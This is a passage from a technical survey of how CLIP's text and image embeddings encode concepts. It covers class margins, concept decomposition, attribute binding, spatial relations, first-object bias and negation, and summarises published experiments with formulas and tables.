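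Directions learned from data can also transfer between categories. In a single example, chosen for illustration, Zhao and colleagues took their learned concept for a group in one category, subtracted the concept for a single member, and added the difference to the concept for birds. The pictures and texts that best matched the result showed or described groups of birds.

### The margin between two classes

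The log-odds formula for zero-shot classification contains the same subtraction. Without the scale factor, it gives the margin between classes $A$ and $B$ for an image embedding $v$:

$$m=v^\top t_A-v^\top t_B=v^\top(t_A-t_B)$$

A positive margin means that CLIP prefers $A$.

To split the margin by concept, write each text embedding as its mean, a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder, as SpLiCE does: $t_A=\mu+\rho_A(\sum_j w_{A,j}c_j+r_A)$, and likewise for $B$. In the difference, the mean cancels:

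$$m=\sum_j\big(\rho_A w_{A,j}-\rho_B w_{B,j}\big)\,v^\top c_j+v^\top\big(\rho_A r_A-\rho_B r_B\big)$$

Each concept contributes the amount by which the two texts differ in it, multiplied by how strongly the picture matches it. In the following example, the weights already include $\rho$ and the remainders are zero.

| Concept | Match with the picture | Weight in "tiger" | Weight in "leopard" | Contribution to the margin |
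|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| striped | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.09 |
| spotted | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | | +0.03 |

"Animal" contributes 0.16 to the score of each class, more than any other concept, but does not affect the choice between them. With a scale factor of 100, the margin of 0.03 gives odds of about 20 to 1 for "tiger".

It is safer to decompose the difference $t_A-t_B$ than to decompose each text separately, because the lasso may pick "store" for one text and "shops" for the other, creating a contrast that isn't there. The decomposition should allow negative weights, which here mean that $B$ has more of the concept. The analyst should also compare the remainder's contribution with the margin, because a contribution of 0.03 is a small part of a score of 0.25 but could account for the whole margin in this example.

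The concept scores in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* can be subtracted in the same way. With the paper's learned matrix, here called $M$ to avoid confusion with class $A$, concept $j$ contributes $(M^\top v)_j\,(M^\top(t_A-t_B))_j$. These contributions explain the margin between the method's scores, not between CLIP's scores.

### Contrastive explanations from 2026

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, split the margin of a ResNet-50 image classifier into contributions from concepts learned from pictures of the target class. They start from a representation with no concepts, gradually add the picture's concepts, and sum each one's effect on the margin. If only a linear layer follows the representation, each concept's contribution is the amount of the concept in the picture times the difference between the two classes' weights for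 it, which has the same form as CLIP's margin.

In their main example, Visser and colleagues ask why the classifier labels a dog "beagle" rather than "English foxhound". One concept that was important for "beagle" in general hardly affected this choice, and another favoured "foxhound". They also report each concept's effect on the two classes separately. In the foxhound comparison, several concepts strongly supported both classes, so their effects partly cancelled. In the comparison with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the classifier confuses with beagles less often, more concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

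To check the rankings, they removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. When the removed concepts favoured the alternative class, it also had more effect than removing the concepts most important for the target class in general. But removing the top concepts for beagle against foxhound also changed how strongly the classifier favoured dogs over everything else, so even a contrastive concept can include much that the two classes share.

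Canizales and colleagues look for a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the answer. For a concept vector $c$ of length one, the simplest removal replaces $v$ with $v-(v^\top c)\,c$, which changes the margin between two texts by

$$-(v^\top c)\;c^\top(t_A-t_B)$$

Removing a concept from a picture's embedding affects the comparison between texts only if the embedding contains the concept and the texts differ in it. The paper's own removal method also keeps the strengths of all other concepts unchanged, which can require a large move when concepts overlap. If two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing one while preserving the other moves the embedding 2.3 times as far as simple removal does.

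The search can find hundreds or thousands of sets per picture, but a few are enough to summarise a classifier's behaviour. In four case studies with other vision models, at least one removal method could cover all the pictures with five or fewer sets, and sets of one or two concepts applied to more pictures than larger sets did. Some sets are hard to believe. For zero-shot CLIP, the single concepts "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops. CLIP may respond to these directions, or removing them may have moved the embedding into an unusual region.

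The search also assumes that restoring a concept never turns the classifier away from its original answer. Canizales and colleagues' tests supported this, but a concept like the one that favoured "foxhound" over "beagle" could violate it, so the assumption needs checking when the two classes are similar.

### Image generation and anomaly detection

If difference vectors carry meaning, other programs should be able to use them. Image generators tend to omit or merge objects when a prompt names several, and *DOS* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses difference vectors to address this without changing the generator. For each pair of objects, such as a carrot and an ice cream cone, it subtracts the embedding of "a carrot mixed with an ice cream cone" from that of "a carrot separated from an ice cream cone", and adds the result to the prompt's end-token and whole-text vectors. It also shifts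 the vectors at the object words, using the difference between "a carrot" and "an ice cream cone".

With the generator SDXL, the share of images that showed every object intact rose from 48% to 64% for objects of similar shape, and from 23% to 48% for prompts with three or four animals. A vision-language model scored the images. In a survey comparing five methods, people chose this method's images most often, with 43–55% of the votes, depending on the type of prompt.

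For the prompts with several animals, 27.5% of the original images had merged objects. Shifting only the object words did not reduce this share (29.5%), but adding only the "separated" minus "mixed" vectors cut it to 16%. This is good evidence that the direction of those vectors represents separation between objects, because adding them reduced merging.

Anomaly detection needs directions for attributes with more than two values. In *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025), the user lists values such as "brown hair", "black hair" and "blond", and a program computes the difference between every pair of their text embeddings. Principal component analysis of these differences gives a small set of directions for hair colour. The program keeps only the part of each image embedding that lies along these directions, and flags an image as unusual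 if it is far from its nearest normal examples.

| Unusual attribute to detect | AUROC with full image embeddings | AUROC along the text directions |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, in coloured handwritten digits | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| Bird type, against varying backgrounds | 82.3% | 95.6% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Eyeglasses in portraits | 83.0% | 98.1% |

The user needn't foresee every anomaly, since the result for birds was still 94.3% with only the normal bird types listed. Removing an unwanted attribute worked less well. When Yun and colleagues deleted the directions for the background instead of keeping those for the bird, the AUROC rose only from 82.3% to 84.8%. Text differences thus seem to give directions along which a concept varies in image embeddings, but they don't capture all of that variation.

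### Colour edits and spatial edits

These successes mostly involve visible attributes and kinds of object. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested whether CLIP's text encoder records changes in spatial relations as well as it records changes in colour. Their dataset, CASP-VL, contains 2,400 colour edits and 1,491 spatial edits, made from Visual Genome, a set of pictures with detailed labels for objects and relations. A program turns the labels into a caption of up to five sentences, such as "A walking giraffe is near a standing ostrich," then changes one colour or one spatial relation, for instance "on" to "beneath". The main test doesn't use the pictures.

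Their measure is called EICS, for Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability. They train a linear probe to name the colour or relation from the original captions only, then apply it to edited captions made from other pictures. For an edited caption $\tilde x$ with new label $\tilde y$, encoder output $h$, probe $f$ and $K$ possible labels,

$$\mathrm{EICS}=\Pr\big[f(h(\tilde x))=\tilde y\big]-\frac1K$$

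A score of zero means the probe finds the new label no more often than guessing would. As a baseline, Garg and Shani train the same probe on a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs in the caption. The table gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models.

| | Colour (12 labels) | Spatial relation (16 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between original and edited caption | 0.943 | 0.992 |
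| EICS at the end token | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| EICS from the average over all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| EICS at the edited word's own tokens | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| EICS from word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| Highest possible EICS | 0.917 | 0.938 |

At the end token, CLIP keeps 94% of the baseline for colour but only 19% for spatial relations. In one test run, the probe gave the same answer before and after 86% of the spatial edits, compared with 51% of the colour edits. The vectors at the relation word's own position identify it almost perfectly, but they begin as a lookup of that word, so this result shows only that the word is still recognisable there. Most of the information about the relation word doesn't reach the end token in a form that the probe can use.

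The probe also did poorly on the original, unedited captions, naming the relation correctly in only 24% of them, compared with 63% for word counts. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the spatial score only from 0.066 to 0.086 on the same run, so the linear probe's simplicity doesn't explain the problem. Larger CLIP models did no better, scoring 0.053 and 0.045.

#### Shorter captions

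Part of the loss comes from the long captions. A five-sentence caption usually contains several relation words, and nothing marks which one is the label. Garg and Shani therefore repeated the test with other kinds of caption. They used a single run, in which the original captions kept somewhat less of the colour baseline than average.

| Captions | Baseline kept, colour | Baseline kept, spatial relation |
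|---|---|---|
| Up to five template sentences | 81% | 18% |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | 87% | 15% |
| Short descriptions written by people | 97% | 31% |
| Only the edited template sentence | 98% | 52% |

The single-sentence condition is the most relevant for minimal pairs. Its spatial EICS is 0.487, so the probe finds the new relation about 55% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. CLIP's embeddings lose about half of what word counts preserve, but they still carry much of the information about the relation. The paper's title fits the longer captions better than the short ones.

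#### Who is where, and whether the picture helps

A relation word such as "on" doesn't show which object is where. Garg and Shani also swapped the two objects in 1,280 single-sentence captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to recognise the swapped version. The probe couldn't rely on word counts, because both versions contain the same words. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may overstate what CLIP records about order, since the original sentence is usually more plausible and the probe could be detecting that instead. Probes for attribute binding do much better.

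Comparing the captions with the picture didn't recover the spatial relation. After a colour edit, the picture had a higher cosine with the original caption than with the edited one in 61.6% of cases. After a spatial edit, this happened in only 34% of cases, though the figure should be near 50% if CLIP ignored the relation. The new relation words may tend to raise the cosine whatever the picture shows, although the average difference was only 0.0014.

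CLIP can still do reasonably well on tests that only require choosing a caption. On the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark where the wrong caption has a different relation, it chose correctly 69.3% of the time. SigLIP did slightly better at 70.6%, but its spatial EICS of 0.038 was lower than CLIP's.

### Pitfalls in writing and reading minimal pairs

An edit can change more than the intended concept. Replacing "near" with "far from", one of the edits in CASP-VL, adds a word and shifts every later word by one position, so the difference vector also includes the effect of a longer text. Replacements with the same number of tokens as the original avoid this. If there are none, a pair that differs only by a neutral extra word shows how much of the change comes from length.

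Plausibility is harder to control. If the first text of every pair describes an ordinary scene and the second an odd one, the average difference vector may partly encode oddness. This part can cancel out if the subjects are chosen so that each concept is the more natural one in about half of the pairs. For example, "a boat is under a bridge" is more natural than "a boat is on a bridge", but a car is more often on the bridge.

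The old word also remained elsewhere in the caption in about 36% of the colour edits and 37% of the spatial edits, often because Visual Genome lists several similar objects in one picture. In one run, the colour EICS was 0.433 when the old colour word was gone and 0.051 when it remained. After Garg and Shani removed all such captions and retrained the probes, CLIP scored 0.391 for colour, above the word-count baseline of 0.326. For spatial relations, it scored only 0.074, below the baseline of 0.366. The leftover words had hidden some of CLIP's sensitivity to colour, but they don't explain its weakness with relations.

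Bux and colleagues excluded pairs that differ only by a negating prefix, such as "comfortable" and "uncomfortable", because the embeddings in each pair are nearly identical. Negating with the word "not" causes different problems.

A small change in cosine is easy to misread. Garg and Shani measured their cosines before CLIP's final projection and without centring, so we should expect high values. Even if two final text embeddings had a cosine of 0.992, CLIP would still give odds of 3.5 to 1 between them for a picture whose cosine with their difference vector was only 0.1.

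A larger change isn't necessarily more informative, either. Spatial edits lowered the cosine twice as much in SigLIP (to 0.984) as in CLIP, but the probe detected the new relation no more often. To judge the size of a change, an analyst can compare it with the effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "a photo of" with "a picture of". To learn whether the change encodes the concept, the analyst has to test its direction on new pairs.

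## Testing whether attribute binding and word order survive in the embedding

Testing whether CLIP records how words belong together requires captions that use the same words in different arrangements, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". Otherwise, a difference between the embeddings could come from the words themselves. Using only the text embedding, researchers have trained either a probe to answer a question about the caption, such as what colour the cube is, or a decoder to reproduce the whole caption.

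### Reading an object's colour from the embedding

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP could match a picture of two coloured objects to the correct caption when the only alternative had the colours swapped. CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time for the rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders of the CLEVR dataset, and 51% and 50% of the time for two sets of rendered animals. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

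Their linear text probes, one for each object, predicted that object's colour correctly in 99–100% of held-out captions on all three datasets. Similar probes on image embeddings reached 95–99%. These figures are for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, but text probes on two smaller models did almost as well.

In one of the animal sets, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so the probes could have used position to find the answer. The researchers built the other set, PUG:SPARE, to remove this link, and the text probes still reached 100%.

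As a control, they trained a new text encoder to list the colours in a caption without assigning them to objects. Probes on its embeddings were right 85% of the time on CLEVR. A probe that had only a list of colours would be right about 56% of the time, because the two objects share a colour in one scene out of eight and the probe would have to guess between two colours in the rest ($1/8+7/8\times 1/2\approx 0.56$). The control encoder must therefore have kept some binding information that its training didn't require, which makes it a poor model of a bag of words. CLIP's result is well above both figures.

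The text probes also worked in crowded scenes. Their accuracy stayed above 80% with up to ten objects, even though an answer counted as correct only if it gave every colour of the shape in question. The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60% as scenes became more crowded.

The colour always comes directly before its noun in these captions, so an encoder that recorded only which words are neighbours would pass the test. The probes had also seen every colour with every object during training. "Brown cube and red cylinder" might be a new combination in the test set, for example, but the probes would already have seen a brown cube in a training caption such as "brown cube and blue sphere".

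### A linear map that restores the match with images

Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes and found a cosine similarity of only 0.09–0.20. The two encoders therefore record binding along largely different directions, which may explain why CLIP makes so little use of this information when it matches captions to images.

Their remedy, LABCLIP, inserts a matrix $A$ into CLIP's score for image embedding $v$ and text embedding $t$:

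$$s(v,t)=v^\top A\,t$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so the score before training is CLIP's own. Training leaves both encoders unchanged and uses the contrastive loss, with a rearranged version of each caption added to the batch as another incorrect caption. After training, the cosine between the two sets of probe weights was 0.65–0.78.

In the table, the CLEVR and PUG:SPARE results come from maps trained on those datasets, and the others come from a map trained on MSCOCO for the smaller ViT-B/32 model. ARO and SugarCrepe are benchmarks in which a model chooses between a correct caption and an altered one.

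| Test | CLIP | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colours swapped | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPARE, colours swapped | 50% | 94% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% |
| ARO, scrambled MSCOCO captions | 48% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, words swapped | 62% | 74% |
| SugarCrepe, words replaced | 80% | 82% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot classification | 56% | 46% |

Not all of these gains come from binding. A map trained on MSCOCO without rearranged captions scored 69% on SugarCrepe's swapped words, which accounts for more than half of the improvement on that test. It did no better than CLIP on ARO's relations (59%) and worse on the scrambled captions (32%), so the gains on those two tests depend on the rearranged captions.

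But a reader can reject a caption such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped" without seeing the picture. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, note that ChatGPT could reach state-of-the-art results on the word-order benchmark from the captions alone. The linear map $A$ could learn the same shortcut. Because all image embeddings share a component, $A$ can lower the score of any scrambled caption regardless of the picture. The CLEVR and PUG:SPARE results are better evidence of binding because both captions in those tests are equally plausible.

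The map also fails on most colour–object pairs that were missing from its training data. When Koishigarina and colleagues kept some pairs out of training in a version of the two-object test, the map was right only 1.3% of the time. Fine-tuning CLIP itself did no better, at 0.3%. When the same scenes were divided so that every pair appeared in training, the map reached 94.3%. It therefore recovers the binding of familiar pairs but shows no sign of a general rule that would extend to new ones.

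The loss of ten points on ImageNet shows that the map affects more than binding, so the map is more useful for diagnosing CLIP than for explaining CLIP's own scores.

### The dominance of the first-named object

The probes recover colours from captions with many objects, but the objects contribute unequally to the embedding. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) embedded captions such as "pizza and apple and desk" and retrieved the most similar text that names a single object. For captions with four objects, OpenAI's CLIP retrieved the first object 50% of the time, the second 21%, the third 14% and the fourth 7%. The six other models they compared also retrieved the first object most often, 44–71% of the time. The bias was weaker for MSCOCO's captions, where OpenAI's CLIP retrieved the first object 35% of the time and each later one 20–22%.

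Only one object can win each comparison, so these percentages show which object dominates. They don't show whether the others are missing. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* describes a more informative test, with a separate probe for each position in the caption. These are the accuracies for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on captions drawn from 72 kinds of object:

| Objects in caption | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
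|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 97% | | | |
| 3 | 91% | 50% | 83% | | |
| 4 | 87% | 31% | 32% | 74% | |
| 5 | 86% | 22% | 19% | 28% | 68% |

The first row suggests that CLIP's embedding of a two-noun caption records which noun came first. If the embedding recorded only which two nouns appear, a probe could name the first one correctly only half of the time, assuming "pizza and apple" and "apple and pizza" are equally common.

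In longer captions, probes identify the middle objects about as well as they would by guessing among all the objects after the first. Such guessing would be right 50%, 33% and 25% of the time for captions with three, four and five objects. The embedding may therefore still contain all the nouns and lose mainly the order of those in the middle. This would also fit the colour probes' success with ten objects, since they had to find the colours of a given shape, not the shape at a given position. The last object does not score highly in every model. In a SigLIP model, accuracy on four-object captions fell steadily from 97% for the first object to 6% for the last.

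#### Effects on matching

Abbasi and colleagues demonstrated the practical effect with pictures in which one object is larger than the rest. For example, a picture might show a large toaster, a car and a hat. CLIP chose correctly 99.6% of the time between captions like "a toaster and a car and a hat" and "a truck and a car and a hat", where the wrong caption replaces the first object. Its accuracy was only 52% with pairs like "a car and a hat and a toaster" (correct) and "a toaster and a car and a truck" (wrong). In the second pair, the wrong caption names the large object first and has its error last, so the bias favours the wrong answer.

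*CLIP Is Shortsighted* describes an experiment that put one to five copies of "This is a photo." before two-sentence captions, which averaged 47 tokens. Retrieval became worse across the CLIP variants as the padding moved the informative words further back.

Ranking concepts by their cosine with a caption is therefore likely to place the caption's first noun too high. A simple check is to embed the caption again with the objects in a different order. If "toaster" tops the ranking only when the caption mentions it first, its rank reflects the wording more than the scene.

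#### A possible origin in the pictures

CLIP's attention mask, which lets later words draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, may contribute to the bias toward the first object, but it does not seem to be the only cause. A CLIP variant without this mask in its text encoder also favoured the first object, though less strongly (44%). Two encoders trained only on text, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, most often retrieved the last object, which suggests that training with images contributes to the bias.

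Abbasi and colleagues propose that the bias comes from the image encoder, whose embeddings reflect large objects more than small ones. In a sample of 200,000 image-text pairs from the LAION dataset, the largest object tended to appear early in the caption. Matching the two embeddings would then train the text encoder to emphasise early words. The bias also grew as a CLIP model was trained on more data, from 2 billion to 10 billion examples. These observations fit the proposal but don't establish it. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary captions and another on captions with the object order shuffled.

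They also prove that the contrastive loss barely penalizes an encoder for dropping a few details. If a caption's content consists of very many independent features, two unrelated captions have a cosine near zero whether or not the encoder drops a few of them, so the loss hardly changes. The argument assumes that the wrong captions in a batch are unrelated to the right one. Swapped captions break that assumption, which explains why LABCLIP's training adds them.

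### Rebuilding the sentence from the vector

A probe tests only for properties that a researcher chose in advance. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues instead trained the language model T5 on about three million web captions to reconstruct each whole caption from its text embedding alone. They then tested it on 18,100 short prompts of increasing complexity. Many were improbable, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that T5 couldn't rely on guessing.

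Excluding prompts with numbers or negations, the decoder reproduced 13.2% of the prompts exactly from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings and 28.5% from ViT-L/14 embeddings. It reproduced 41.6% from Sentence-BERT embeddings, which have the same number of dimensions as those of ViT-L/14. To check that the task was possible, Kamath and colleagues trained a control encoder to produce vectors that T5 could decode. The decoder reproduced 92.9% of the prompts from this encoder's 1,024-dimensional vectors. A single vector can therefore encode these sentences, and CLIP's low scores aren't due to the decoder being unable to write them.

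| Type of prompt | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0% | 33.0% | 54.0% |
| an orange cat | 38.2% | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8% | 23.6% | 32.8% |

The exact-recovery rate in the first row probably understates how much the embeddings retain. The decoder tended to add details that weren't in the prompt, such as turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", and one extra word makes the whole answer wrong. ViT-B/32's embeddings can hardly have lost the word "cat" 97% of the time when "an orange cat" can be recovered exactly from them far more often.

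The same strictness explains much of the contrast with the colour probes. "An orange cat and a brown dog" has four content words. If the decoder got each one right 70% of the time, independently, it would get all four right $0.7^4\approx 24\%$ of the time, which is the score for ViT-L/14. The decoder also had to choose from its whole vocabulary, while the CLEVR probes chose among eight colours for a given object. Still, some of the errors were failures of binding, since the decoder often attached attributes to the wrong nouns.

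Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP is more likely to mismatch images and captions when the captions can't be decoded from their embeddings. They used 600 pairs of pictures whose captions differ in one word, such as "before" and "after". CLIP ViT-L/14 failed to match both pictures with their captions 83% of the time when the decoder got either caption wrong, and 47% of the time when it got both right. They conclude that recoverable text is necessary but not sufficient for correct matching, though "necessary" is slightly too strong because CLIP succeeded in 17% of the cases where decoding failed.

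#### Reconstruction as a training loss

If lost text limits CLIP, training the encoder to keep it should help. Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, fine-tuned CLIP with a frozen T5 decoder attached to the text encoder. Write $y_i$ for another caption of the same picture, $W$ for a learned matrix and $\pi$ for the probability that the decoder assigns to a text. The added loss is

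$$L_{\text{rec}}=-\frac1B\sum_i \log \pi\big(y_i\mid W^\top t_i\big)$$

It is low when the decoder can write $y_i$ from the embedding of the original caption. Kwon and colleagues used a different caption as the target because using the original made the encoder increasingly sensitive to exact wording, and the embeddings of paraphrases moved further apart.

Average accuracy on five benchmarks of word relations was 52.0% for CLIP and 62.2% after ordinary fine-tuning with altered captions as wrong answers. Adding the reconstruction loss raised the average to 63.9%, though giving it too much weight lowered the average to 61.8%. A different loss, which pulls paraphrases together without decoding, gave 63.8%, and the two combined gave 64.1%. Reconstruction therefore helps a little, but a loss without a decoder worked about as well, so the results don't show that the gain comes from recovering the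 text.

### Where attributes attach to objects

The end token can encode that the cube is red only if the effect of "red" on it depends on "cube". In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) intervened in the text encoders of image generators to find the layer at which this dependence begins. They blocked other positions from attending to the attribute word, one attention layer at a time, and counted how often the requested concept was missing from the generated image.

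Blocking the attribute word raised this share by 58.5 percentage points in the first layer but by only 1.0 in a middle layer. The size of the change in the encoder's output doesn't explain this difference, because blocking words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the output 8.4 times as much but raised the share by only 1.5 points. By the middle layers, other positions seem to already contain the relevant information from the attribute word.

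Attention in the first layer also distinguishes correct attribute–object pairs from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 in one encoder and 0.965 in another. Most of this separation comes from proximity, since "red" usually stands next to its noun. Controlling for distance lowered the AUROC to 0.62–0.66. Attention links an attribute mainly to nearby words and, more weakly, to the correct noun. That is enough for captions like "red cube and blue sphere", but it might fail for "the cube beside the sphere is red", a kind of caption that none of these colour tests includes.

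This evidence is limited in two ways. The main masking result concerns missing attributes, which are a different error from attributes attached to the wrong object. The generators also receive the vectors at all positions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what reaches the end token. Garg and Shani probed the end token across CLIP's layers and could barely read colour from it until the last two. Together, the two studies suggest that an attribute joins its noun early and that the result reaches the end token late.

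Relations may take more processing steps to encode than attributes such as colour. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) describes a miniature CLIP trained on captions with both "left" and "right". Because "X left of Y" then means the same as "Y right of X", the encoder has to combine the relation word with the order of the objects. A one-layer text encoder failed, but a two-layer one succeeded. The original CLIP has twelve layers, so a lack of depth alone can't explain its limits, but the experiment illustrates why a relation is harder to encode than a colour.

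### Why colour binding survives and spatial relations fade

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's text embeddings contain more information than a bag of words, but Garg and Shani found that a bag of words contains more information about spatial relations than the embeddings do. These findings are compatible because the researchers investigated different questions.

| | Colour binding | Spatial relations |
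|---|---|---|
| Captions | Two short phrases in the main test | Up to five sentences |
| Question | Which colour does this object have? | Which relation does the caption now state? |
| Probe | One for each object | One for all captions |
| Training captions | Same template as the test | Original captions only, tested on edited ones |
| Score from the words alone | About 56% | High, because the answer is one of the words |

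The most important choice in these tests is the baseline, which here is word counts. Word counts can't show which of two colours in a caption describes the cube, so CLIP does better than them if it records any binding. They do show whether the caption contains "on" or "beneath", so CLIP does worse whenever the end token loses part of that word's identity. Both results can occur with the same embedding, because it can record how some words are grouped while losing others.

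Caption length explains only part of the loss, because colour survived almost intact in equally long captions, so the type of relation must also matter. Kamath and colleagues' decoder showed the same difference on short prompts. It exactly recovered 82% of prompts describing one object with an adjective, but 18% of those describing two objects in a spatial relation.

The probes also differ in how much they must generalise. Each colour probe is trained on a single object, with captions that follow one pattern. The relation probe has to detect "beneath" for any pair of objects, after training on captions where relations and objects appear in their usual combinations. If CLIP encodes "beneath" somewhat differently for a cat than for a bridge, a single linear probe will miss information that separate probes could find.

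Garg and Shani's test with swapped objects resembles the colour test more closely, but its probe did little better than guessing. The probe had only about 1,000 training pairs to learn which nouns usually come first. Excluding relations such as "near", where order hardly matters, didn't help. The low score may be due to too few examples as well as missing word order, especially since the position probes could identify both nouns in "pizza and apple".

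A fairer comparison would train a separate probe for each noun to classify it as the upper or lower object, using single sentences in which both orders are equally plausible. The embeddings probably contain some of this information. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP's map only on captions with rearranged nouns and adjectives, accuracy on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, stayed at 31%. Training it on spatial examples instead raised accuracy to 54% with the same frozen embeddings.

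## Analysing negation in the text embedding

Adding "not" barely changes a caption's wording but should reverse which pictures fit it. Analyses of the same embeddings seem to disagree about how well CLIP captures negation. Plots from 2025 suggested that CLIP hardly distinguishes "a dog" from "no dog", but a probe in 2026 distinguished captions from their negations almost without error.

### NegBench

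Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, introduced NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they listed objects it shows and absent objects that often appear in similar scenes. In one task, the model finds a picture from an ordinary caption with a denial added, such as "there is no fork". In the other, it chooses among four captions, which can affirm objects, deny one, or affirm one and deny another.

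On the multiple-choice task with MSCOCO pictures, the original CLIP was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most other models were closer to 25%, and larger encoders did no better. On the VOC2007 photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption only affirmed something, but 3% of the time when the caption only denied something.

A score so far below chance means that the errors are systematic. For example, one picture shows a motorbike but no person. The correct caption says there is no person, and a wrong one says there is no motorbike. A model that recognised the motorbike but ignored the word "no" would choose the wrong caption, because it mentions the motorbike. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency "affirmation bias".

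However, complete insensitivity to "no" would not explain the 82%. The wrong options usually include a false denial of something in the picture. If CLIP could not distinguish "a motorbike" from "no motorbike", it would often choose the false denial even when a correct affirmation was available.

Alhamoud and colleagues' plots seemed to support the simpler reading. They embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis. CLIP's embeddings of affirmative and negated captions overlapped. CoN-CLIP, a version retrained for negation, separated negated captions from affirmative ones but moved the negated captions for all objects towards a single point. A text-only sentence encoder separated the objects along one axis and negation along another.

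Such a plot shows only the directions of greatest variance. Two groups can overlap in the plot and still differ consistently along one of the hundreds of other directions.

### A probe at each layer

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction. They took 4,000 MSCOCO captions and had a language model negate each one in varied wording. They then trained a linear probe at every layer of the text encoder to tell original captions from negated ones using the end token's vector. At layer 4, the probe was at least 99% accurate in three CLIP models. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in early or late ones.

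This result fits an earlier experiment in *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024). The experiment used causal tracing, which changes the encoder's internal vectors one at a time and measures the effect on the output. In layers 0–3, changing a vector affected CLIP's handling of negation almost only when the vector was at the negating word's position. Information about the negation seems to stay there at first and reach the end token later.

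But a list of the words in each caption would also reveal most negations, since few ordinary captions contain "no" or "without". The probe's 99% therefore shows only that a trace of the negating word reaches the end token, not that the encoder records which object the word applies to or that the trace affects the match with a picture.

### Measuring the direction from "X" to "not X"

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied the finished text embeddings, using objects from MSCOCO. For each object $X$, they calculated a difference vector:

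$$\Delta_X=t_{\text{not }X}-t_X$$

The difference between the embeddings of "X" and "not X" had an average length of 0.31. For embeddings of length one, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95. The two embeddings are therefore similar, which helps explain why the plots overlap. If the embeddings of two objects have a cosine of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart, and in a balanced set of captions the variance between the objects is about four times the variance between affirmation and negation.

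The difference vectors for different objects had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas random directions would average about zero. "Not" therefore moves the objects' embeddings in broadly similar directions.

The third measure tests whether the movement is useful. Alshehri and colleagues ranked pictures by $v^\top\Delta_X$, where $v$ is the image embedding. The AUC was 0.70, meaning a picture without $X$ scored higher than one with $X$ 70% of the time.

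The wording of the negation also matters. A related test removed the part of each negated embedding that points along "X" and ranked pictures by the rest. The AUC was 0.65 for "not a X", 0.59 for "without a X" and only 0.53 for "no X".

A direction shared by all objects can't perform negation by itself. Adding the same vector to "cat" and "dog" changes each picture's score by the same amount for both queries, but "not cat" should lower the scores of cat pictures and "not dog" those of dog pictures. Alshehri and colleagues tested this by swapping the parts left after removing the shared direction, for instance using the one from "not a dog" for cats. The AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. The shared direction therefore mainly marks that the text contains a negation, while the part specific to each object encodes which pictures to avoid.

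### Why pictures that contain X still win

The score for "not X" is the score for "X" plus the effect of the difference vector:

$$v^\top t_{\text{not }X}=v^\top t_X+v^\top\Delta_X$$

Alshehri and colleagues measured an average effect of −0.017 for pictures with $X$ and +0.008 for pictures without it. The table combines these averages with invented but typical cosines for "X".

| Picture | Cosine with "X" | Effect of "not" | Cosine with "not X" |
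|---|---|---|---|
| Contains X | 0.250 | −0.017 | 0.233 |
| Lacks X | 0.190 | +0.008 | 0.198 |

"Not" changes both scores in the right direction, but it closes only 0.025 of a gap of 0.060. The picture with $X$ still wins.

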